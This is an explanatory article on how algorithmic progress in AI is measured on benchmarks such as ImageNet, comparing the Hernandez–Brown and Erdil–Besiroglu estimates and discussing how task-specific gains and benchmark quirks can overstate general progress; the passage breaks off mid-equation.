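# Task-specific gains and general algorithmic progress in AI benchmarks

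## How is algorithmic progress measured on a benchmark?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods people use to train AI systems, as distinct from growth in the amount of computation they use. Researchers usually measure it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. They pick a score and compare how much computation the best methods from an earlier and a later year needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition and found that the computation needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Forecasters who use such figures in predictions about AI as a whole assume that the savings extend beyond the benchmark.

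### Training and its cost

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier runs the colour values of a picture's pixels through this calculation and outputs a score for each possible label. The parameters are random at first, so the labels are too. To train the network, a computer runs a labelled picture through it (the forward pass), compares the output with the correct label, and works backwards to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error (backpropagation). It then moves each parameter a little in the better direction and goes on to the next pictures. One run through the whole dataset is called an epoch, and the image classifiers of the 2010s commonly took dozens of epochs to train.

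Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition, multiplication or the like, as Our World in Data's *artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) explains. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a rule of thumb for the total. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so one full pass costs three times the forward pass alone:

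training compute ≈ 3 × (operations per forward pass) × (epochs) × (examples in the dataset)

If the details of the network are missing, one can instead multiply the training time by the number of chips, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. Either way, the count covers only the final training run, not failed experiments or the computation used to run the finished system.

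### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Paid online workers had checked the labels. An annual contest used part of the collection from 2010. From 2012 the contest's training set stayed fixed at 1,281,167 images in 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds. The organisers tested entries on another 100,000 images, whose labels they did not release.

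Researchers usually score ImageNet classifiers by top-1 or top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five highest-scoring labels. The ImageNet contest used top-5 because each image has only one official label, even if it shows several objects. A picture labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and top-1 accuracy would count "apple" as an error even though it is a reasonable answer.

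The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed visual features and had top-5 error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% entry was trained on some extra ImageNet pictures; with only the contest's data, the error was 16.4%. Most researchers had believed that a vision system needed careful hand design, but a year later the vast majority of contest entries were networks of AlexNet's type. The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5% wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer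 Vision* (2026).

AlexNet became a reference point partly because of this history and partly because it is convenient. Researchers kept testing new designs on the same images for years, which gives a long series of results to compare. AlexNet's training compute is also fairly well known. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put it at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. With 90 epochs over 1.28 million images, the rule of thumb above gives about 1.4 billion operations for each forward pass. The chip-time method gives a similar total. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, which comes to about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP using Epoch AI's typical figures for 2012 hardware. The difference of about 30% matters little when the gains being measured are tenfold or more. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5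 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet.

### Holding the score fixed

Hernandez and Brown trained their own copy of AlexNet from public code and took its top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, as the target. They then counted the operations that each later network needed to reach the same accuracy. The efficiency gain is the ratio:

efficiency gain = (compute the old method needs for the score) ÷ (compute the new method needs for the same score)

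A method that reaches the same benchmark score with half the compute has an efficiency gain of 2. Some papers, including *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), call this the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

Computer scientists have an older and cleaner way to compare algorithms, which is to work out how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, without running any program. To sort a list of n items, bubble sort takes on the order of n² steps, while quicksort takes about n log n on average. For a thousand items, that is roughly a million steps for bubble sort and ten thousand for quicksort. For a million items, it is roughly a trillion steps for bubble sort and twenty million for quicksort.

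Neural networks can't be analyzed this way. Sorting has a clear criterion for success, but a classifier may be right 79% or 84% of the time, and somebody has to decide what accuracy is good enough. There is also no agreed measure of how hard it is to tell a whippet from a greyhound in a photograph, comparable to the length n of a list. And no theory predicts how many training steps a given network will need to reach a given accuracy, so researchers have to train it to find out.

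Most machine learning papers report a record score without the compute used to reach it. Hernandez and Brown object that such records are hard to combine. A rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much greater achievement than a rise from 89% to 94%, though both are five points, and neither converts into the units used for translation or chess. The compute needed to reach a fixed score at least has the same unit on every task. One can also fix the compute and measure how far capability has risen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both methods.

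Counting operations instead of dollars excludes hardware improvements from the measurement. Entrants in the DAWNBench contest cut the cost of training a classifier to a set ImageNet score from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to reach that score fell only tenfold over four years. Dollar costs also reflect faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of existing chips.

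The ratio includes gains from better training data, which is why Epoch AI's newsletter uses the term "software progress" in preference to "algorithmic progress". Distillation, where developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, complicates the measurement. DistilBERT, a distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT for about 3% of BERT's training compute. By the usual count, that is a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain, but this count excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

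### Doubling time and effective compute

Gains over different periods are hard to compare directly, so researchers convert them into a doubling time, the time in which the efficiency gain doubles and the compute needed for the score halves. If the gain over a period T is G, and it grew at a steady rate, then G = 2^(T/D), where D is the doubling time. Taking logarithms and solving for D gives

doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln G

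Suppose the best method of January 2020 needs 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach some score, and the best method of January 2023 needs 3 × 10¹⁸. The gain is 10-fold and T is 36 months. The doubling time is 36 × 0.693 ÷ 2.303, or about 10.8 months, equivalent to a 2.15-fold gain per year.

The formula uses only the two end points, and it can produce implausible numbers over short periods. OpenAI once retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 two months later with a fifth of the original compute, which gives a doubling time of 25 days. At that rate, the gain over a year would have been 5⁶, or 15,625-fold. Hernandez and Brown list the doubling time but warn that it reflects a short period of work by mostly one group and should not be compared with trends produced by a whole research community over years.

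Effective compute combines the efficiency gain with the growth of computing itself:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

In the invented example, a laboratory that uses five times as much compute in 2023 as in 2020 has fifty times the effective compute. It can train a system that would have taken fifty times its 2020 compute with the old methods. Hernandez and Brown made this calculation for the field's largest experiments. Compute in those experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on ImageNet had grown 25-fold by then, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

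The 25-fold efficiency gain was measured on image classifiers at AlexNet's level of accuracy, while the 300,000-fold growth in compute comes from the largest training runs of any kind, including systems for playing Go. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the gain on one benchmark applies to quite different tasks. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and they grant that some of the progress is specific to its domain. They still thought 25 was more likely too low than too high, in part because the compute needed to train a machine translation system had fallen by a factor of about 60 in only three years.

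The efficiency gain used in the multiplication comes from scaling new methods down to match an old score, but effective compute describes scaling old methods up to match a new one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often treat the two as the same quantity, though they may differ. They agree if a better method cuts the compute needed for every score by the same factor, but that is only a convenient assumption.

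### General and task-specific gains

A general gain is an efficiency gain from a method that also helps on a wide range of other tasks. One example is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The layer then has to supply only a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. ResNet, the ImageNet winner of 2015, made the idea famous, but it isn't specific to images. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections throughout. Hernandez and Brown count them among the techniques they call "relatively task-agnostic", but allow that even these might save little on some kinds of reasoning task.

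A task-specific gain comes from a method that helps on one benchmark and little elsewhere. Hernandez and Brown found an extreme case, a gain specific to their target score, which was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the standard recipe cut it tenfold at fixed intervals. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st epoch, when the first cut came, so the two researchers lowered the rate smoothly instead. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but hardly changed the accuracy of the fully trained networks.

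Many methods fall between these extremes. AlexNet was trained on random crops of each photograph and on their mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048 with very little extra computation. According to the AlexNet paper, the network would otherwise have had to be much smaller. Mirroring a photograph rarely changes what it shows, so the trick is useful for nearly any task with photographs. It doesn't help language models, because writing a sentence backwards changes the sentence. Whether to call such a gain general depends on what one wants to predict. It can be treated as general in a forecast about software that reads satellite pictures, but it is irrelevant to a forecast about chatbots.

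An efficiency gain on ImageNet is a single ratio that combines task-specific gains with general algorithmic progress, and the two can't be separated from the ratio alone. Anyone who wants to use it beyond ImageNet therefore has to ask how much the compute needed for other tasks has also fallen.

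## What did the ImageNet measurements find?

Two studies produced the standard figures for ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown retrained a set of networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results and found a halving time of nine months, with a wide margin of error.

### Retraining the networks

Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet and 14 later networks from public code, mostly with the settings that came with it. As a check, they tried other learning rates on one network, ResNet-18, and the suggested values worked best. For a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, they used figures from its developers at Google.

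For each network, they multiplied the epochs it took to reach AlexNet's 79.1% by the number of pictures and the operations per picture. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per picture. EfficientNet-b0 took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Each epoch has the same 1.28 million pictures, so that number cancels:

efficiency gain = (90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

(The figure of 1.4 billion operations given earlier for AlexNet is about twice as high because Hernandez and Brown count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. This doesn't affect the ratio.)

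The table lists the networks that held the efficiency record at some point. The total gain is the gain from fewer epochs multiplied by the gain from less compute per epoch.

| Network | Year | Epochs needed | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from less compute per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
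| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The record-setting models saved training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed only 8 epochs. ShuffleNet, designed for phones, saved mostly by using less compute per image. EfficientNet-b0 cut the number of epochs by a factor of 22 and the compute per epoch by only a factor of 2.

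Many newer networks needed more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy than the most efficient earlier network did. VGG-11 has a higher final accuracy than AlexNet, but it needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's score. ResNet-50 needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet, a smaller gain than GoogLeNet had already made. The 44-fold trend therefore follows the most efficient network available at each date, not the typical one.

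Hernandez and Brown report a doubling time of 16 months (the end-point formula gives about 15). Over the same seven years, the original Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient.

### How firm is the figure of 44?

The ratio depends heavily on when AlexNet's training stops. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. The doubling time is less sensitive and would rise from about 15 months to 17 by the end-point formula.

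The measured gain is also sensitive to EfficientNet-b0's training time. The model needed only four epochs, so one more would have cut the gain to a factor of about 36. The four-epoch figure comes from a special experiment by Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's developers, that used one epoch of warm-up. EfficientNet's usual training recipe starts with five epochs of warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value.

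Hernandez and Brown also used a smoother learning-rate schedule for every network they retrained except AlexNet, which kept the stepped schedule from its original paper. The smoother schedule often raised efficiency by a factor of two to four. If it did so for ShuffleNet v2, that network's 25-fold gain would have been only 6- to 12-fold without it. A better schedule is a real improvement in method, but AlexNet might have benefited from it too.

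Hernandez and Brown think that the factor of 44 is more likely too low than too high. AlexNet's developers tuned it for the accuracy it reached, while later developers tuned their networks for higher scores. The retrained copies also fell somewhat short of their published accuracy. MobileNet v2, for instance, reached 68.5% top-1 accuracy, compared with 72.0% in its paper. The copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original, which made the baseline harder to beat. The measurement also leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier vision systems, which might be a factor of 100 or more.

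OpenAI repeated the comparison at the accuracy of ResNet-50, 92.9% top-5, and found a 10-fold gain with a doubling time of 17 months. The agreement with the first comparison's doubling time is weaker support than it seems, because OpenAI's web page about the study lists the two networks' compute as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, a ratio of 23, not 10.

### Which techniques produced the gain?

Hernandez and Brown credit five techniques: batch normalization, residual connections, sparsity, appropriate scaling and architecture search. They ran a few ablations, which remove one component to see how much it contributed, but relied mostly on the papers that introduced the techniques. They note that researchers have an incentive to emphasize what is new in their own work.

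Batch normalization rescales the numbers passing through a layer so that, over a batch of pictures, they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This allows larger training steps. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold saving from *Batch Normalization* (2015), in which training an image classifier to a set accuracy took 2.1 million steps instead of 31.0 million. Batch normalization alone reduced the number only to 13.3 million, a 2.3-fold saving. The rest came with other changes, including a learning rate five times as high, weaker measures against overfitting and less distortion of the training pictures. Some of these changes depended on batch normalization, since the original network broke down at the higher learning rate. But the training pictures were also shuffled more thoroughly, which was possible without batch normalization.

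The method doesn't require images, and language models use related forms of normalization. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a gain of less than twofold from changes to normalization in a small language model. However, that experiment compares newer forms of normalization with older ones, so it doesn't measure how much a language model gains from using normalization at all.

Hernandez and Brown don't quantify the effect of residual connections, which aren't specific to images either. They note only that ShuffleNet and EfficientNet use them. ResNet-50's 2.2-fold gain over AlexNet doesn't isolate the effect of these connections, because ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization.

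Sparsity means that each unit in a layer takes input from only some of the units in the previous layer, which saves operations. Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least a 4.3-fold gain. This is GoogLeNet's entire gain, which they attribute to sparsity because GoogLeNet's designers described it as their inspiration. This is weak evidence. GoogLeNet used more operations per picture than AlexNet and gained only by needing fewer epochs. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, its designers, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), only approximated a sparse structure with dense blocks, because the hardware of the time was very slow at irregular sparse calculations. They also call it "questionable" whether their guiding principles explain the network's quality.

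*ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provides cleaner evidence from controlled comparisons. An image network's layer produces many channels, each a map of where some pattern occurs in the picture. Zhang and colleagues divided the channels into groups, let each output draw on only one group, and shuffled the channels between layers so that information could spread. At a fixed 140 million operations per picture, eight groups gave a top-1 error of 32.4%, against 33.6% without grouping. In a very small network, with 13 million operations, grouping cut the error by 4.4 points. These are changes in accuracy, so one can't compare them directly with a 4.3-fold saving in training compute, but the effect looks modest at the larger size.

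Grouping channels doesn't require image input. Many language models use a similar design, mixture-of-experts, which sends each piece of text through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate from earlier literature that mixture-of-experts improves efficiency about twofold.

Appropriate scaling means choosing a network's size to suit the target score. A network designed for a much higher score wastes compute when it is trained only to match AlexNet's. Hernandez and Brown made ResNet-50 shallower by a factor of 1.4 and narrower by 1.2, lowered its image resolution by 1.3, and reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.1. But AlexNet was already the right size for its score, so this gain is an improvement on ResNet-50 and does little to explain why later networks beat AlexNet.

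Depth and width can be adjusted in any neural network, but resolution is specific to images. In language models, the comparable choice is how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the better division developers adopted after 2022 had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

In architecture search, a program generates network designs, trains them briefly and uses the scores to propose better ones. EfficientNet-b0, which came from such a search, needed 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet v2, and Hernandez and Brown give the search as the likely reason. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) credit their results to a combination of better architecture, better scaling and customized training settings. Those settings included an automatically chosen set of image distortions, so the factor of 1.8 does not measure the effect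 of search alone.

It also excludes the compute used to search for the design, since Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run. Tan and Le reused the range of possible designs from *MnasNet* (2018), an earlier search that took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. That search trained about 8,000 candidates for five epochs each, or about 40,000 epochs in total, while EfficientNet-b0 reaches AlexNet's accuracy in four. If the EfficientNet search was equally large and an epoch took as much compute for each candidate as for the final network, someone would have to train EfficientNet-b0 about 230 times in place of AlexNet to save as much compute as the search used.

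Search is a general procedure that one could also run on speech or text, but the *MnasNet* search used ImageNet pictures and rewarded designs for accuracy on them. Of the five techniques, search is the most likely to have produced something fitted to the benchmark.

The credited gains can't be independent factors. Multiplying the four that have numbers gives 14 × 4.3 × 2.1 × 1.8, or about 228, without counting residual connections, while the whole measured gain is 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown warn that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. The same pattern appears for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where a set of changes gave a combined gain of 7.9, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7. So although most of the five techniques would work on tasks without images, nobody can use these numbers to calculate what share of the 44-fold gain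 is general.

### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown also compared pairs of systems on three other tasks. The largest gain was in translation from English to French, where the transformer (2017) matched seq2seq (2014) with 61 times less compute, meaning that efficiency doubled about every six months. The factor of 61 is seq2seq's compute, about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, divided by the compute the transformer had used when it passed seq2seq's score, which was about 20% of its full training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

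4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

According to OpenAI's page, the seq2seq baseline was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of separately trained networks. An ensemble multiplies the training compute and usually raises the score only a little, so it is easy to beat on efficiency. A larger transformer showed a ninefold efficiency gain after one year over GNMT, a stronger single predecessor from 2016. Both comparisons also reflect the arrival of one unusually successful design, so they are poor evidence of a steady rate of progress.

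In Go, AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, about a year later with one-eighth of the compute. The fivefold saving in Dota 2 is harder to interpret, because the game's publisher changed the rules roughly every two weeks during the original system's ten months of training. That system had to keep adapting, while the retrained one played only the final version. Some of the saving therefore didn't come from better algorithms, but Hernandez and Brown couldn't determine how much. Their warning against comparing the Dota rate with long-run trends also applies to Go.

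All these tasks had attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress. Hernandez and Brown leave open whether the trend extends to tasks that had not.

### A statistical estimate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu collected published ImageNet results for 124 image classifiers, at most three from any one paper, instead of retraining networks themselves. For each classifier, they recorded the year, the top-1 accuracy, the number of training images and the training compute, which they usually had to estimate. They left out retrained copies of older networks because newer software might have improved them. They also left out networks from architecture search, such as EfficientNet, because their accuracy probably changes differently with scale.

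The aim was to find out how much each year added to accuracy once compute and data were accounted for. The statistical model uses the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the product of two sigmoids, apart from random noise:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With the fitted values, they are:

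C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures ÷ 1.28 million)

Neither sigmoid can exceed 1, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is. For AlexNet, the year terms and logarithms are all zero, so the formula gives σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%, close to the actual accuracy of about 63%. For a 2017 network with the same compute and number of pictures, it gives 73%, and the extra 12 points come entirely from the later date. The formula doesn't describe any algorithm and instead uses the year as a proxy for all of them.

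The doubling time follows from comparing two ways to raise C. Waiting a year adds 0.159. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. The time that adds as much as one doubling of compute is

doubling time = ln 2 × 0.154 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years

or about eight months. To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to many random resamples of their data. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

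That interval is very wide, with the compute needed for a given score falling by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 10 each year. Over seven years, the slowest rate compounds to a gain of about 10 times and the fastest to about 13 million times. The central estimate gives a gain of about 670 times, compared with the 44 times that Hernandez and Brown measured, but their 16-month doubling time is well within the interval. The two studies are therefore consistent with each other, but they leave the rate uncertain.

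Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for their shorter central estimate. One is that AlexNet's score is an easy target, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. The other is that retrained networks benefit from faster modern software, which hides some of the progress. The second is less convincing because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and faster software mostly performs the same operations in less time.

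In the formula for D, the yearly term is only 0.019, and its interval includes zero. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that better algorithms mainly saved compute and did little to reduce the need for data. In the earlier study, EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer epochs, and Hernandez and Brown described such savings as data efficiency. The two findings are compatible because Erdil and Besiroglu count only distinct pictures as data, so they treat another pass over the same pictures as extra compute.

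They also asked how much of the total rise in accuracy came from algorithms. This has no single answer, because the two sigmoids make the effect of each change depend on what has already changed. For example, if five years pass and compute grows tenfold, the fitted formula has accuracy rising from 60.7% to 76.7%. The five years of algorithmic progress add 12.5 points if they come first, but only 10.3 if the extra compute comes first. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each change's contribution over every possible order. Here the average for algorithms is 11.4 of the 16 points, or 71%.

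Erdil and Besiroglu made this calculation for pairs of well-known networks, with data as a third factor. Algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 42% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger network. They account for only 25% of the improvement between two later networks, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L. Epoch AI summarizes the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

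### What the yearly term includes

The yearly term covers everything that made later networks score higher on ImageNet with the same compute and number of images. This includes residual connections, image distortions that help only with photographs, and any gains from researchers tuning their settings to the same benchmark year after year. All of these shorten the estimated doubling time in the same way, and the fitted value of 0.159 does not show how much each contributed.

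Some contributions may not involve training. A classifier can score higher by averaging its predictions over many crops of each test picture. In *Batch Normalization*, averaging over 144 crops cut one network's top-1 error from 25.2% to 22.0% with no additional training. That 3.2-point drop is larger than the 2.5 points a year that Erdil and Besiroglu's formula attributes to algorithms in the 2012–2017 example. The formula has no term for the number of crops, so if later papers used more of them, the difference would be included in the yearly term as algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by using a single central crop to score every network they retrained.

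The estimate can also be wrong because developers choose how much compute to use. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the year reflects only the average quality of algorithms at the time, and some laboratories have better algorithms than others. If those laboratories also train on more data or compute, some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to scale, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use their better algorithms to train with less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. The simulations used data on language models, and the sizes of the errors depend on invented assumptions, but Whitfill argues that the problem affects almost every estimate of this kind. Hernandez and Brown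 avoided it by retraining networks, which let them decide how much compute each one got.

The nine-month figure is still in use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own progress without more computing hardware. To estimate one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates. Three come from language models and one, with a weight of one-sixth, comes from ImageNet. The average is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The ImageNet estimate happens to equal this average, so leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the others would not change the result.

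## Why might a gain on one benchmark overstate general progress?

Researchers can become more efficient on ImageNet by inventing learning methods that work on many tasks or methods that help only on ImageNet. Matthew Barnett made this point in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). Barnett wanted to forecast when AI could automate most of the important tasks in the economy. One input was the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, and much of the data on that rate came from ImageNet. But only the general gains matter for the forecast. Barnett concluded that measuring progress on any narrow task will, in theory, overestimate general progress, but didn't estimate by how much.

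### Splitting a gain into two parts

Efficiency gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and one can write the argument as an equation:

ln(efficiency gain on a task) = g + s

The measured gain on a benchmark can be written as g + s, where g is the contribution of general methods and s is the contribution of methods that help only on that task. Researchers have no reason to keep a task-specific method that makes their results worse, so s shouldn't be negative. If g is the same for every task, the measured gain can't be smaller than the general gain.

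Suppose that task-specific methods account for a factor of 4 in the 44-fold gain on ImageNet. (The 4 is invented, because nobody has measured the real factor.) General methods then account for the remaining factor of 11, and the doubling time over seven years rises from about 15 months to about 24:

84 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 44 ≈ 15.4 months

84 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 11 ≈ 24.3 months

The error grows if a forecaster extends the trend. Over ten years, the faster rate gives a gain of about 220-fold and the slower one about 31-fold, a sevenfold difference.

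The equation doesn't represent how the methods work together. Some task-specific methods help only in combination with a general one, so the choice of which to credit is arbitrary.

### Fitting the benchmark's quirks

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study behind the nine-month estimate, thinks much of the progress on ImageNet is "overlearning". Researchers can adapt their networks to its peculiarities without using more compute or data, and the statistical model counts the resulting rise in accuracy as algorithmic progress. As evidence, Erdil points to experiments with networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures. These networks did worse on ImageNet but better on more varied picture sets after further training.

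Many of ImageNet's peculiarities are in its labels. Its creators searched the internet for pictures of each category and asked people whether the category was present, without showing them the alternatives. A school bus could therefore end up labeled "passenger car". Some categories are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks had learned to exploit these flaws.

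They relabeled the 50,000 pictures that researchers commonly use for testing. The candidate labels for each picture were its original label and the answers of six networks. If all of these agreed, the original label stayed. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged each candidate, and a picture could keep several labels. A network's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the picture's labels.

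In tests by Beyer and colleagues, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels among the less accurate half of the networks, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half. Some of this drop is expected as scores approach 100%. But several networks already agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did, so a network that then improved until it matched the original labels perfectly would have become worse at describing the pictures.

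For example, 87% of the pictures labeled "desktop computer" also contain a monitor, and 78% contain a keyboard. A network that recognized every object and picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned cues about which correct label was the official one. Pictures that come up in a search for "desktop computer" may, for instance, differ slightly in style from those that come up for "monitor".

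Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such biases. The cucumber images are better evidence of this than the desktop computer images, where VGG16, a network from 2014, already matched 60% of the labels. For the cucumber images, picking at random among the correct labels would match the ImageNet label 74% of the time. VGG16 matched it 71% of the time, while the two later networks reached 89% and 93%.

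These results are about accuracy, so they don't give a value for s, the saving in compute. They matter more for the nine-month estimate, which draws on networks across a wide range of accuracy, than for the 44-fold gain. The 44-fold gain was measured at AlexNet's accuracy, well below the range where the relation weakened. Beyer and colleagues say that techniques that improved ImageNet scores had usually worked on other tasks too. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that more accurate networks also made more humanlike errors, but that it had become hard to tell whether further gains were meaningful or came from fitting the benchmark's quirks.

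### Faster feedback

Erdil also argues that progress is faster on a benchmark because researchers get quick feedback. They can try an idea on ImageNet, look at the score and adjust. The *MnasNet* search tested thousands of designs this way in a few days. For a task that no AI system can do yet, there may be no score to improve, or every design may score zero. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave the same reason for halving Hernandez and Brown's rate in a forecast of advanced AI.

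This argument applies better to task-specific methods than to general ones. If quick feedback on ImageNet helps someone discover residual connections, researchers working on other tasks can adopt them without equally quick feedback. They still have to adapt the method and find whatever else their task requires, which may be slow. Quick feedback on ImageNet therefore raises s on ImageNet but can also raise g.

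### Choosing benchmarks where progress was fast

A benchmark can also overstate typical progress because of how people choose it. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at fields such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. But she warned that many such estimates are "optimistic rather than representative", because people tend to notice and report the problems on which progress is fast. She trusted contests planned in advance more than examples chosen afterwards.

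Grace's data on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) show how much faster progress can look on a selected problem than on a broader set. Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. In the field's regular contest, the time needed for industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared repeatedly fell by about 19% a year between 2007 and 2011, a 1.2-fold annual speedup. Grace also reproduces a list of problems that a SAT researcher selected to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 5.6-fold annual speedup. The two periods differ, and faster hardware may explain part of the second figure, but it can hardly explain most of it.

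The contest also provides a rough test of whether developers tuned their programs to the benchmark. The organizers publish the problems and reuse some of the industrial and handcrafted ones, so developers could tune their programs to those. They can't do this for the random problems, which are new each time. Grace reports that progress was greater on the random problems and infers that tuning had little effect. Her tables support this only in part. The time needed fell by 29% a year for the harder random problems but by only 12% for the easier ones, compared with 19% for the problems that developers had seen. Random and industrial problems also differ in kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

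Progress may also be faster on what is easy to measure. Grace gives the example of speech recognition, where accuracy under set conditions is easy to measure but the range of conditions in which the software works well is not. Developers who guide their work by that accuracy may improve it faster than they widen the range, even though users care about both.

Later researchers have repeated these warnings. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that the problems that receive the most investment may tend to be ones on which people are already making progress. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) complain that many bold claims about algorithmic progress rest on inadequate data or "narrowly focused problems". They tried to avoid this by gathering algorithms from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

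### Does a narrow task always overstate?

Barnett's conclusion holds for every task only if general methods help all tasks equally. To drop this assumption, one can add a coefficient b for how much general methods help a particular task compared with the average task:

ln(efficiency gain on a task) = b × g + s

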